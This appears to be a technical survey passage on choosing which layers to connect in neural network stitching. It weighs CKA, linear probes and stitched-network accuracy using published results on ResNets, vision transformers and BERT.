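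Both scores could also be high at once, for example if a prompt adds the same vector to the activations of every token. Subtracting the unprompted activations leaves exactly that vector, so a probe can identify the prompt perfectly. CKA centres the activations first, which removes the vector, so the CKA score is exactly 1.

A small change barely affects CKA, even when the change differs between tokens. Usama and Chang show that the gap between CKA and 1 shrinks roughly with the square of the size of the change, so halving a small change cuts the gap to about a quarter. They compared two conditions of one model, but the same insensitivity can make neighbouring layers look interchangeable when they differ in a small way that matters for the receiver.

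### How residual connections carry information forward

Residual connections help to explain why information stays readable long after a network has computed it. Let $x_\ell$ be the residual stream after block $\ell$, and let $r_k$ be what block $k$ adds to it. For a later block $m$,

$$x_m = x_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{m} r_k$$

If a probe reads a label from $x_\ell$ along a direction $w$, its score at block $m$ is

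$$w^{\top}x_m = w^{\top}x_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{m} w^{\top}r_k$$

When the later blocks add little along $w$, the score hardly changes and the same probe can still read the label, even if none of those blocks use it. A high score halfway through a network therefore doesn't show that the network computed the information there.

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen and colleagues found that probe accuracy barely improved across long stretches of some large ResNets. They probed these networks just before and just after each residual addition, and concluded that the residual connections were important for preserving the information.

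Shortcuts can also leave part of a network without useful information. Alain and Bengio trained a deliberately impractical 128-layer network to classify handwritten digits, with one long connection that skipped the first half. The network learned the task, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the skipped layers. A reader of these probe results would correctly avoid taking source activations from the first half.

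### Choosing the steepest rise

If information persists once it appears, the layer where it becomes readable may be more informative than the layer with the highest probe score. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, define the "belief point" as the layer where the probe score rises most in a single step. They use it to choose where to analyse how a language model represents a concept such as toxicity or truthfulness.

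Their score for a concept direction $\theta$ is the dot product $\theta^{\top}x_\ell$, averaged over examples that contain the concept, rather than accuracy. This average can jump because the activations have become larger, or because the score has risen equally for examples without the concept. For choosing a connection, it would be better to apply the rule to held-out accuracy and look for its steepest rise.

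The rule can also give quite different depths in different models. For toxicity, the belief point was at a similar relative depth in both models, layer 22 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 14 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B. For truthfulness, it was layer 14 in Gemma and layer 1 in Llama. Pairing layers by their belief points would therefore be consistent with the relative-depth rule for toxicity but contradict it for truthfulness.

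Applied to accuracy, the rule would select block 14 of ResNet-50, where the probe's error falls by ten points. The number of channels also doubles there, which gives the probe twice as many inputs. The two earlier doublings changed the error by only one point each, so the extra inputs probably don't explain the whole drop. Still, a rise in accuracy at an architectural boundary warrants caution.

### What a CKA map looks like

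A CKA map is a grid with one row for each layer of the first network and one column for each layer of the second. Each cell contains the CKA between its row's layer and its column's layer, usually shown as a colour. If we compare a network with itself, the values on the diagonal are all 1, and the values near it tend to be high because neighbouring layers have similar representations.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the CKA map between two separately trained copies of a small network can look much like the map of one copy compared with itself. Their example was ResNet-38, which is fairly shallow and narrow. The best match for a layer then tends to lie on or near the diagonal. When they compared wide networks with deep ones, matching layers were at roughly the same relative depth, as long as neither network had the large blocks described below. In these cases, CKA leads to much the same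 choice as the relative-depth rule.

The maps of ResNets also have a checkerboard pattern, because activations taken after residual additions are more similar to each other than to activations from inside a residual block. If a search includes both kinds of location, its results could reflect this architectural difference, so it makes sense to compare the same kind of location in both networks.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the layers within individual ResNets using CKA and found large squares of very high scores in the maps of wider or deeper networks, which they call the block structure. It usually covered many consecutive layers in the later part of the network. It also appeared in narrower networks trained on less data, which suggests that it depends on the network's size relative to its training set.

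Nguyen and colleagues compared two large networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Layers inside the blocks, which score high when compared within one network, were highly dissimilar between the two networks, while layers outside the blocks still showed some similarity.

### A few images can produce a block

In each layer of a block, the first principal component accounts for most of the variance, so the CKA between two such layers depends almost entirely on how similar their first components are. Within one network, the first component is nearly the same throughout the block, so every pair of layers scores close to 1. Between two networks, every pair of block layers also gets nearly the same score, but that score can be low.

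*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced the shared component to a small group of images that produced unusually large activations. These images had blue backgrounds in one ResNet-164 and white backgrounds in another with the same architecture but different starting weights. Plain blue images strongly activated the first network but not the second, and plain white images did the reverse.

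A simplified example shows how much this affects the map. Suppose that in each network, 10% of the images lie equally far along the first component and the rest lie at zero. CKA between any two block layers then depends only on how many of these dominant images the two networks share. It is 1 if they share all of them, about 0.20 if they share half, and about 0.01 if they share none.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the dominant images caused the blocks by recomputing the maps without them. Removing the 10% of images with the largest positions along the first component eliminated the blocks in all three training runs they examined. In one run, removing 1% was enough. Other kernels were also sensitive to these images, but linear CKA produced especially strong blocks.

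The dominant component may contribute little to the network's performance on its task. Nguyen and colleagues suppressed the blocks during training without reducing accuracy on new images. But a receiver trained in the usual way may still rely on that component, so a stitching layer can't safely omit it.

This evidence comes from ResNets trained on fairly small image datasets. The test is easy to apply more widely, since it only involves removing the inputs with the most extreme activations, recomputing the CKA map and checking whether the best pair of layers changes. If it does, a few unusual inputs determined the ranking.

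### Choosing a pair from a flat region

Probe accuracy and CKA don't identify a single best pair of layers where both are nearly flat. If probe accuracy varies by less than one point from layer 6 to layer 12 of the source network, keeping every layer within one point of the best leaves seven layers, or 84 possible pairs with a 12-layer receiver. If CKA is also nearly constant over many of those pairs, which pair scores highest may depend on which inputs were sampled.

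Layers with equal scores aren't necessarily interchangeable, because they may differ in information that the probe's labels don't cover or in low-variance directions that hardly affect CKA. The layers inside Nguyen and colleagues' blocks had high CKA with one another but still transformed their inputs nonlinearly.

To find out whether such differences matter, we have to change the network and measure its output. Nguyen and colleagues removed residual blocks one at a time while keeping the residual connections. Removing residual blocks from the middle stage had little effect on accuracy in networks with block structure, but reduced it more in networks without that structure. This suggests that some flat regions do contain redundant layers, at least when the result goes to the network's own later layers.

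Usama and Chang replaced activations from prompted runs with activations from unprompted ones. In 16 of 17 models, replacing them at the five layers with the lowest CKA changed the output more than replacing them at the five with the highest. Part of this difference is expected, because where CKA is close to 1 the two sets of activations may be almost the same, so swapping them would change little whatever the layer does.

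Palit and colleagues found that a concept a probe can read may have little effect on the model's immediate output. When they switched off features in Gemma-2-2B that contributed to the toxicity probe but not to the model's choice of next token, the average toxicity score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, but the next token never changed. A connection that preserves the probe's score may therefore preserve information that the receiver's later layers barely use for the task.

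None of these experiments connects two networks, so they can't identify the best pair either. When many pairs have similar scores, it is practical to fit a few by direct matching and measure the accuracy of the stitched networks. Spreading these trials across the flat region is better than testing only the highest-scoring pairs, which often come from neighbouring layers. If the stitched networks are equally accurate, the pair with the earliest source layer and the latest receiver layer needs the least compute, because it leaves the fewest layers to run.

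## Tests where the correct match is known in advance

Suppose we train the same architecture twice, from different random starting weights. The obvious match for each layer of one network is then the layer in the same position in the other. A good similarity score should be highest for that match, and researchers can count how often it is. They can also alter a layer in a known way and check whether the score changes as it should.

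### Finding the same layer in another copy

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* introduced this layer-identification test along with CKA. The researchers trained ten copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They compared each layer of one copy with the nine layers of another, leaving out the output layer, and recorded which of the nine scored highest. Linear CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing.

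Other scores did much worse. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the directions in the two layers along which the activations correlate most strongly, and applying an invertible linear map to either layer doesn't change its result. Its two versions picked the counterpart 1.4% and 10.6% of the time. The $R^2$ of a linear regression picked it 45.4% of the time. CKA without its normalisation picked it 22.2% of the time, probably because layers with large activations then score high against every layer.

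Balogh and Jelasity repeated the test with ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers, also trained on CIFAR-10. The ResNets have eight blocks and the transformers twelve, so a random guess would be right one time in eight for the ResNets and one time in twelve for the transformers. Linear CKA found the counterpart 96.11% of the time in the ResNets but only 34.81% of the time in the transformers.

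| How the most similar layer was chosen | ResNet-18 | Small vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Linear CKA | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Direct matching, smallest leftover error | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Direct matching, highest relative accuracy | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Task loss matching, highest relative accuracy | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | 19.2% | 18.3% |
| PWCCA | 12.5% | 8.3% |

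The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the distance between two layers after one has been rotated or reflected to match the other as closely as possible. PWCCA is a version of CCA that gives more weight to directions that account for more of a layer's activations. PWCCA's results exactly equal the rates expected from guessing, as they would if it always chose the same layer as the best match.

The comparison between scores isn't entirely fair, because Balogh and Jelasity prepared the activations differently for different scores. For CKA, each row contained all of an image's activations, while for PWCCA and the Procrustes distance, each grid position or token had its own row.

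In the ResNets, the error left after direct matching did almost as well as CKA, although linear regression had done poorly in the original test. The difference may come from how the maps were fitted. Balogh and Jelasity used one small map for all grid positions, fitted it on 100 training images and measured the error on test images. A regression on all the activations of a wide layer has far more parameters, so it can fit many layers well, including the wrong ones.

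### Why the transformer results differ

Balogh and Jelasity relate the low success rates to an earlier finding that vision transformers have more uniform representations across their layers than convolutional networks do. If neighbouring blocks are nearly alike, small differences between training runs can decide which one scores highest. The test also counts a miss by one block as a complete failure, even though that error might make little difference to a connection.

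Some transformers give better results. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* also tested ten English-to-German translation models, each with 12 encoder sublayers. Linear CKA correctly matched sublayers to their counterparts 73.6% to 95.6% of the time, depending on where in the sublayer the researchers took the activations. These models differ from the vision transformers in task and training data, and the researchers also treated every token as a row, so we can't tell which difference matters most.

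CKA had no clear advantage over CCA in the translation models. Its lowest accuracy, 73.6%, came from activations taken after the residual addition, where one version of CCA reached 95.2%. A stitching layer between transformers usually has to replace these activations, which are called the residual stream.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Layer identification only checks which layer scores highest. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* tests whether a similarity score tracks differences in what a linear probe can read. The score should respond to changes that affect probe accuracy (*sensitivity*) but not to changes that don't, such as a different random seed (*specificity*).

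The researchers first ran a simple check of each property on BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 768 units. For specificity, they compared layers within one copy of BERT and between copies with different seeds. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one copy was further from layer 7 of another copy than from any other layer in its own network. CKA did better. By that measure, the two layer 7s were closer to each other than layer 7 was to layers 4 or 10 of the same network.

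The sensitivity test compared BERT's last layer with copies of it from which principal components had been deleted, starting with the smallest. A change counted as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between two models trained with different random seeds. The probe predicted whether a film review was positive or negative, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Score | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy at that point (originally 80%) |
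|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Because CKA weights components by variance, it did not detect the damage until only about 23 of the 768 components were left. By then, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

The full tests turn these checks into a number. Let $F$ be the probe accuracy of a representation and $d$ a measure of dissimilarity, such as $1-\mathrm{CKA}$. We collect many representations, take the one with the highest probe accuracy as the reference $A$, and compute two quantities for every other representation $B$:

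$$|F(A)-F(B)| \qquad\text{and}\qquad d(A,B)$$

The result is the rank correlation between the two lists, often measured with Kendall's $\tau$. This is the share of pairs of entries that the two lists put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means the orders agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The collection for the specificity test contains every layer of several copies of a network. The sensitivity test uses versions of one layer with different numbers of components deleted. With BERT and the film reviews, CKA had the highest $\tau$ of the three scores on specificity (0.73, against 0.71 for Procrustes and 0.64 for PWCCA) and the lowest on sensitivity (0.56, against 0.68 for Procrustes and 0.69 for PWCCA).

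### The tests repeated on image classifiers

Balogh and Jelasity ran both tests on ResNets and vision transformers, with three datasets. They also included direct matching, using the relative accuracy of the stitched network as the similarity score. Each cell below gives Kendall's $\tau$ for sensitivity, then for specificity:

| Networks | Linear CKA | PWCCA | Procrustes | Direct matching, relative accuracy |
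|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.55 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.86 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.83 / 0.65 | 0.73 / 0.53 | 0.74 / 0.78 |
| Transformer, SVHN | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.62 / 0.30 | 0.70 / about 0 | 0.67 / 0.74 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 0.78 / 0.84 | 0.83 / 0.66 | 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.81 / 0.86 |
| Transformer, ImageNet | 0.59 / 0.71 | 0.84 / 0.45 | 0.64 / 0.50 | 0.78 / 0.79 |

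The table leaves out the ResNets trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, because some of their published sensitivity results are identical to those from a different test, which looks like a copying error.

CKA scored higher on specificity than on sensitivity in all five rows. For the CIFAR-10 ResNets, CKA and the probe ordered about 93% of pairs the same way on specificity ($\tau$ = 0.86) and about 78% on sensitivity ($\tau$ = 0.57), ignoring ties.

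On CIFAR-10, sensitivity was lowest near the end of the network. In the ResNets it fell from 0.66 at block 5 to 0.43 at block 8, and in the last transformer block it was 0.29. Probe accuracy on image classifiers tends to be highest in these late layers, so a shortlist based on it may limit CKA to the layers where it is least reliable. In the transformers trained on SVHN, however, sensitivity rose towards the last block.

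Direct matching had higher sensitivity than CKA in four of the five rows, and similar or better specificity in all five. These results are a good reason to try direct matching before relying on CKA alone.

*Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* (Hayne, Jung and Carter, 2024) extended the original tests to the high-dimensional layers of convolutional networks. Balogh and Jelasity cite both papers as evidence that scores such as CKA can be insensitive to changes that strongly affect predictions and too sensitive to changes that don't.

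### What this means for using CKA with probes

The tests support using probes alongside CKA, because a probe can detect a loss of information that CKA misses. But the four-input example showed that the receiver layers need probing too, which requires one more probe per layer.

The specificity results are weaker support for CKA than they appear. Probe accuracy in image classifiers usually rises with depth, so the reference tends to be a late layer, and the accuracy gap grows with distance from it. Counting the blocks between two layers would therefore also give a high rank correlation. The test shows that CKA follows depth across random seeds, but not that it adds anything to the relative-depth rule.

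Equal probe accuracy also doesn't make two layers equivalent. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* uses 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned with different seeds. The copies performed similarly on ordinary examples, but on one set of unusual sentences their accuracy ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. CKA on ordinary examples correlated only weakly with these differences (average $\tau$ of 0.33). For ResNets tested on corrupted images, $\tau$ was 0.04. A pair of layers chosen by CKA on ordinary inputs may therefore behave unpredictably on unusual ones.

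CKA and probe accuracy sometimes give largely the same information. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* describes a network made eight times as deep by repeating its layers. CKA rated more than half of the layers as very similar to the last, and probe accuracy levelled off less than halfway through the network. Both results suggest that the later layers were redundant, but neither shows which of those layers would make the best connection.

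### Changing CKA by moving a few activations

In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) deliberately lowered CKA while leaving a layer usable for classification. They copied the layer's activation matrix, shifted the activations of some inputs in the copy by the same distance in the same direction, and computed CKA between the two matrices.

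Their main theorem gives the score for very large shifts. Let $\rho$ be the fraction of inputs that move, $m$ the average of their original activations after centring, and $\gamma$ the layer's effective dimension. As the distance grows, CKA approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\gamma}$$

where $\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the average squared length of the centred activation vectors. The direction of the shift doesn't appear in the formula. A large enough shift accounts for nearly all the variance in the copy, so the copy's first principal component only records which inputs moved. CKA then depends on how well that one division of the inputs fits the similarities in the original layer.

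The limit can be tiny. If we move one input out of 10,000 and leave the rest unchanged, CKA approaches about 0.0007 when $\gamma = 50$ and the moved input's original activation vector has average length.

Davari and colleagues altered the activations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in the last layer before the output of a small convolutional network, then measured CKA between the original and altered versions. Moving a single image's activations lowered CKA, but only when the distance was fairly large. Shifting a whole class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes quickly lowered CKA to about 0, even though the same linear classifier could still classify the images from either version with over 90% accuracy.

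A stitching layer can often cope with such a shift. If the source layer contains it, and $v$ is a column vector of length 1 in the direction of the shift, the map

$$a \mapsto a(I - vv^{\top})$$

removes that direction and with it the shift. The only cost is whatever else the layer encoded along $v$. If the receiver layer contains the shift, the stitching layer would have to create it, which an affine map can usually only approximate. But that doesn't matter if the receiver's later layers ignore the direction $v$. In both cases, CKA could reject a pair that would connect well.

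Davari and colleagues also retrained a network to produce CKA maps they chose. One part of the training loss kept the network's outputs close to the original ones, and another rewarded similarity to the target map. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%. Accuracy fell only to 85.4% when they raised the CKA between the first and last layers to a high value, and to the same figure when they lowered the CKA between all layers. When the target map was a picture of a Christmas tree, the retrained network had an accuracy of 85.5%.

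In the last hidden layer of one of these networks, a group of images from a single class had moved away from the rest. The theorem describes this kind of shift, although the training loss did not specify it.

### How much these manipulations matter in practice

Davari and colleagues say that some of these changes may not occur in many applications. They recommend particular caution when nobody knows how a model was trained, as with many downloaded pre-trained models. Such models are also natural candidates for stitching.

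Ordinary networks can have outliers, as the dominant images in large ResNets showed, and we can see their effect by recomputing CKA without the most extreme inputs. To check for shifted classes, we can compute CKA separately within each class and average the results, because centring within a class removes any shift that all its members share. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* did this for ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 and got values similar to CKA on all the images, so shifts of whole classes don't seem to have influenced CKA much in those networks.

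CKA can also be too high. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 with a copy trained on random labels and an untrained copy. The early layers had fairly high CKA across all three, although their filters looked completely different and linear probes showed that their features differed in usefulness. Probing would help here if we probe both networks.

A similarity measure can pass the layer-identification test and be less sensitive to shifts than CKA. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* proposes a measure that showed the same pattern as CKA when comparing the layers of ten CIFAR-10 models. Unlike CKA, this measure stayed nearly constant under shifts that kept the classes linearly separable.

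### A wider set of tests

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 similarity measures using six tests on image, language and graph networks. A graph network processes data made of linked items, such as papers that cite one another. Averaged over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

Most of the tests compare whole models at their last hidden layer, so they provide little evidence about choosing layers. The exception checks whether the similarity between two layers of the same network falls as the layers get further apart. In the examples that Klabunde and colleagues report in detail, the rank correlation between CKA and closeness in depth was 0.96 for BERT and 0.87 for ResNet-18. CKA is therefore good at recovering the order of the layers in these networks, but that order is already known.

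Another test is more relevant to whether two networks rely on the same information. Klabunde and colleagues added artificial clues to the correct label to the training data and varied how often the clues were right. They then measured how well each score separated models trained on clues of different reliability. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, CKA got 1.00 for ResNet-18 but 0.38 for BERT. Even for language models, where CKA ranked first overall, a high CKA value doesn't show that two models use the same features of the input.

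Klabunde and colleagues point out that tests of this kind depend on assumptions about which representations should be similar. They checked that the models behaved as intended, but two models with the same behaviour may still work differently inside.

### The counterpart and the best connection

Layer identification assumes that layers in the same position should match. That assumption is reasonable for testing a similarity score, but the layer in the same position isn't necessarily the best place to connect two networks. In Balogh and Jelasity's experiments, task loss matching gave the highest accuracy at that layer only 35.3% of the time in ResNets and 10.0% in vision transformers.

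They count this as a failure of task loss matching and attribute it to out-of-distribution activations. For someone who only needs an accurate stitched network, the result means that other pairs often work at least as well. In the transformers, direct matching, which tends to avoid such activations, also gave the highest accuracy at the counterpart only 11.9% of the time. When many pairs have almost the same accuracy, a very small difference can decide which comes first, so these percentages don't show how much accuracy we would lose by choosing the counterpart.

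When a network is stitched to itself, the correct match for each layer is its own position, because a stitching layer that leaves the activations unchanged reproduces the original network exactly. Yet task loss matching gave the highest accuracy at that position only 63.75% of the time in ResNets and 24.17% in vision transformers. CKA always passes this version of the test, because the CKA of a layer with itself is 1.

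The relative-depth rule also passes the layer-identification test perfectly, since corresponding layers in two networks with the same architecture are at the same depth. On this test, CKA can at best equal a rule that needs no computation. A high success rate therefore shows that CKA can detect a real correspondence, but not that it does better than the rule, which it must do to be useful for choosing layers.

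CKA might be more useful when the architectures differ, but then a layer has no agreed counterpart in the other network. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* compared networks of different depths, with and without residual connections, and concluded from their CKA maps that deeper networks in effect insert new layers between the old ones. The maps look orderly, and the other scores showed no meaningful pattern. But nobody can calculate a success rate without a list of correct matches, and the relative-depth rule also assumes that the new layers are evenly inserted. To find out whether CKA chooses better pairs than the rule in such networks, we have to stitch them together and measure the accuracy of the stitched networks.

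## Whether CKA tracks the accuracy of stitched networks

Csiszárik et al. and Bansal et al. measured both CKA and stitched accuracy for the same pairs of layers, and found connections that worked well despite a low CKA. However, they compared the two measures only at same-numbered layers of networks with the same basic architecture. Their results therefore show how far CKA and accuracy can diverge at one position, but not how well CKA ranks different positions.

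### CKA while the stitching layer trains

Csiszárik and colleagues trained the image networks ResNet-20, Inception v1 and Tiny-10 (a simple ten-layer convolutional network) from several sets of random starting weights. They then joined networks of the same architecture at the same layer. The lowest relative accuracy with task loss matching was 80%, after the first convolution of ResNet-20.

To see how CKA changes as a connection improves, the researchers joined ten pairs of Tiny-10 networks at the third layer. For each pair, they started from the least-squares map and trained it on the task. At each step they computed CKA between the mapped source activations and the receiver's own activations. CKA fell while the stitched network's performance improved. The $R^2$ of the map also fell, but that was inevitable because training started from the map with the highest possible $R^2$.

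Someone choosing layers would compute CKA between the two layers before adding a stitching layer, so that score doesn't depend on how the stitching layer trains. The experiment instead measured CKA after the stitching layer, and it shows that a stitching layer can work better by making the source activations less like the receiver's.

A further experiment suggests that variance is a poor guide to which directions the receiver uses. Csiszárik and colleagues restricted the map to rank 4, 8 or 16, so that it could pass on only that many directions. At the same rank, a map trained on the task gave higher accuracy than one that kept the directions explaining the most variance in the activations. CKA weights directions by variance, so it can give most of its weight to directions that the receiver hardly uses.

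### Driving CKA down on purpose

Csiszárik and colleagues also stitched a ResNet to itself, starting with a stitching layer that left the activations unchanged. They trained this layer to keep the classifications accurate while lowering the CKA between its output and the original activations. After two passes over the training data, CKA had fallen from 1 to below 0.7, but accuracy was essentially unchanged. For comparison, CKA after ordinary stitching averaged 0.92 for ResNets and 0.88 for Tiny-10, over ten pairs of networks and all layers.

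The CKA of the unmapped layers would have been a good guide here too, since the two layers were identical and scored 1, and the connection worked. But if we treat the trained map as the last part of the source network, its output becomes the source layer. That layer has a CKA below 0.7 with the receiver layer, yet it connects without any further map. A rule that rejected pairs scoring below 0.7 would therefore reject a working connection.

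The researchers had to optimise for this outcome, so we can't infer from their result how often it occurs in ordinary networks. Networks trained in different ways are better evidence of that.

### Where CKA and stitching agree

Bansal and colleagues compared CKA with the stitching penalty, which is the stitched network's error minus the receiver's error. A negative penalty means that the stitched network does better than the receiver. They used ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 for the comparisons below:

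| Difference between the networks | CKA | Stitching |
|---|---|---|
| One is untrained | High in early layers, lower in later ones | Small penalty in early layers, large in later ones |
| 80 or 160 epochs of training | High | Works, and longer training helps the source |
| Trained with or without labels | 0.35 to 0.9, depending on the layer | Penalty of at most 3 points |
| A quarter or twice the usual width | 0.7 to 0.9 | Small penalty in early layers; a wider source improves a narrower receiver |
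| 5,000 or 25,000 training images | As low as 0 | Negative penalty for the source trained on more images |

CKA and stitched accuracy agree about the untrained network, so CKA can help to tell a useless source layer from a usable one. The untrained network's early layers probably work because they still pass on most of the information in the image, and the receiving network can do the remaining processing.

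CKA is much less informative about which layers are usable. The network trained without labels used SimCLR, which teaches a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. Its CKA with the supervised network was lower than the CKA between two supervised networks with different starting weights. Yet the drop in accuracy from stitching was in the same range for both pairs, whichever network supplied the early layers. Since the drop never exceeded 3 points, a layer with a CKA of 0.35 was at most slightly worse than one with 0.9.

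The comparison by number of training images is less direct, because CKA was measured between networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images, while the receiver in the main stitching experiment was trained on 10,000. Still, the negative penalty is consistent with a general limit of CKA, which can show that two representations differ but not which one is better.

These results also show why a correlation between CKA and accuracy would be hard to find among well-trained networks. When every connection's accuracy is within a few points of the best, any score has little variation to predict. Fine-tuning can reduce the variation further. When Bansal and colleagues froze the early layers of an untrained ResNet-164 and retrained all the later ones, they could no longer reliably tell the untrained early layers from trained ones.

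### High accuracy between distant layers

Accuracy may also be a poor measure of whether two layers match. Hernandez and colleagues (2022) found that a stitched network can be highly accurate even when a late layer of one network feeds a much earlier layer of another. Balogh and Jelasity confirmed this with task loss matching and found that it holds even within a single network. Stitching a network's late layer into its own early layer makes the data pass through some layers twice, and stitching an early layer into a late one skips the layers between. In many cases the stitched network was as accurate as one that connected a layer to itself.

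This helps to explain why CKA and task loss matching so often chose different layers in the layer-identification test.

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that task loss matching reaches distant layers by producing out-of-distribution activations. To test this, they trained a separate detector network for each receiver layer. The detector takes that layer's activations as input and first learns to classify the images that produced them. If its raw score for class $c$ is $z_c(a)$, the energy of an activation $a$ is

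$$E(a) = -\log\sum_{c} e^{z_c(a)}$$

Energy is low when the detector gives at least one class a high score. A second round of training pushes the energy below −25 for activations from ordinary images and above −7 for activations from a large collection of unrelated images. The detector can then measure the energy of activations from a stitching layer.

The researchers summarise the result as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stitched activation has higher energy than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two kinds of activation completely.

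With task loss matching, many pairs had an AUROC close to 1 even though the stitched network was highly accurate. The main exceptions were early layers connected to themselves or to their counterparts in another copy. Even matching layers received out-of-distribution activations in the vision transformers and near the end of the ResNets. This happened in some self-stitched networks whose stitching layer initially left the activations unchanged, so training had moved them away from a solution that already worked.

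Balogh and Jelasity built a ResNet whose layers all had the same grid size. Its distant layers still connected well through out-of-distribution activations, so a difference in grid size doesn't explain the effect. They also stitched distant layers of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and got high accuracy after training each stitching layer for only five epochs.

The detectors show that the activations are unusual, but not that their unusual features cause the high accuracy, because a detector may respond to a difference that the receiver's later layers ignore. Still, the explanation is more plausible because direct matching gave high accuracy only when the activations looked ordinary.

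### Networks that rely on different information

Matching layers can connect well even when the two networks have learned different things. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* with coloured versions of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In one version, each digit had its own background colour, so either shape or colour was enough to classify it. They trained some networks to rely on shape and others to rely on colour.

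Every source network, even one trained only on plain patches of colour, connected successfully to a receiver that relied on shape, at all five positions tested. The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, so the researchers then fitted and tested the stitching layer on plain colours with no digits, using a receiver trained on grey digits. The stitched network was 100% accurate at every position, compared with 99.0% for the receiver on its own digits.

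They could even do without a source network. They generated random vectors in clusters, one cluster per class, and fed them through a stitching layer into a trained receiver. With image networks of the ResNet-50 type, the results depended on where the connection was:

| Source and receiver | Accuracy at six positions, earliest to last | Receiver on its own task |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise into an ImageNet network | 5%, 4%, 97%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 76% |
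| ImageNet network into a birdsong network | 15%, 19%, 25%, 46%, 76%, 88% | 78% |
| Stylised-image network into an ImageNet network | 11%, 11%, 18%, 30%, 45%, 49% | 76% |

The birdsong network classifies spectrograms, which are pictures of sound, into ten species. In the stitched network, its ten outputs represented ten ImageNet classes instead. The stitched network's accuracy exceeded the receiver's accuracy on birdsong only at the last position, just before the final linear layer, where success is evidence only about the source network.

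The noise is a stronger example because it worked even though several nonlinear layers followed. Smith and colleagues attribute this to clustering, because the stitching layer only has to move each class's cluster to a place that the receiver classifies correctly, as with a collapsed source layer. In their MNIST version of the experiment, accuracy fell as they spread the clusters out. The failed connection from the stylised-image network also fits this explanation, since that network was much less accurate on its own task than the ImageNet network.

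Smith and colleagues did not measure CKA, but it could miss the same difference. If both layers group the images tightly by class, with the classes equally far apart, their similarity matrices are proportional and CKA is 1, whichever cue each network uses. If the colours were assigned at random, one network would group the images by colour and the other by digit, and CKA would be close to 0. Comparing layers on inputs where possible cues disagree is therefore a useful check, if such inputs exist.

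High relative accuracy can also understate a loss when most answers are easy to guess. Csiszárik and colleagues fed an Inception network trained on ImageNet into one that predicts 40 yes-or-no attributes of faces. Relative accuracy was 99.8% at the earliest position and 97.0% at the last. Always giving the more common answer for each attribute has a relative accuracy of 87.6%. The last connection therefore loses 3% of the receiver's accuracy, but about a quarter of its advantage over always giving the more common answer.

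### When the reason for success matters

Balogh and Jelasity, like Smith and colleagues, object to using stitching to measure similarity. Their objections need not be a problem for someone who only wants a working network. If the stitched network is accurate on the inputs it will actually receive, it makes no difference whether its internal activations are unusual or the source relied on an unexpected cue.

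Which information the source passes on matters if the inputs may change. If the source in the MNIST example passes on only the background colour, the stitched network classifies every digit correctly as long as each digit keeps its colour, but is right only about one time in ten if the colours become random. A test set with the original colours would not reveal this. Smith and colleagues consider such shortcuts common in trained networks, which is why they want comparisons to detect them.

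The stitching layer can also learn a shortcut. In *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) added small coloured marks to CIFAR-10 images so that the colour indicated the class. Neither network had seen such marks in training, but stitching layers fitted on these images learned to use them. Removing shortcuts from the original networks' training data is therefore not enough if the stitching layer's data contains them.

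Unusual activations matter if we want to use other tools on the stitched network, because a probe or steering vector fitted to the receiver's ordinary activations may not work on very different ones. They could also be a problem if we reuse the stitching layer for another task, because training adapted the layer to the first task's labels.

In these cases, it makes sense to test the stitched network on shifted inputs and check whether its mistakes resemble the receiver's. CKA and probe scores from ordinary inputs can't replace these tests.

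### Fitting the map to more than the task

Direct matching is optimized to reproduce the receiver's own activations, so it avoids many unusual ones. It is also a stricter test of a pair of layers. When Csiszárik and colleagues used it, accuracy collapsed at several layers where task loss matching succeeded.

Some of these failures may come from how direct matching weights errors. Csiszárik and colleagues improved direct matching in Tiny-10 by giving more weight to errors on large activations. They also tried weighting each activation by its effect on the receiver's output, but found no consistent gain.

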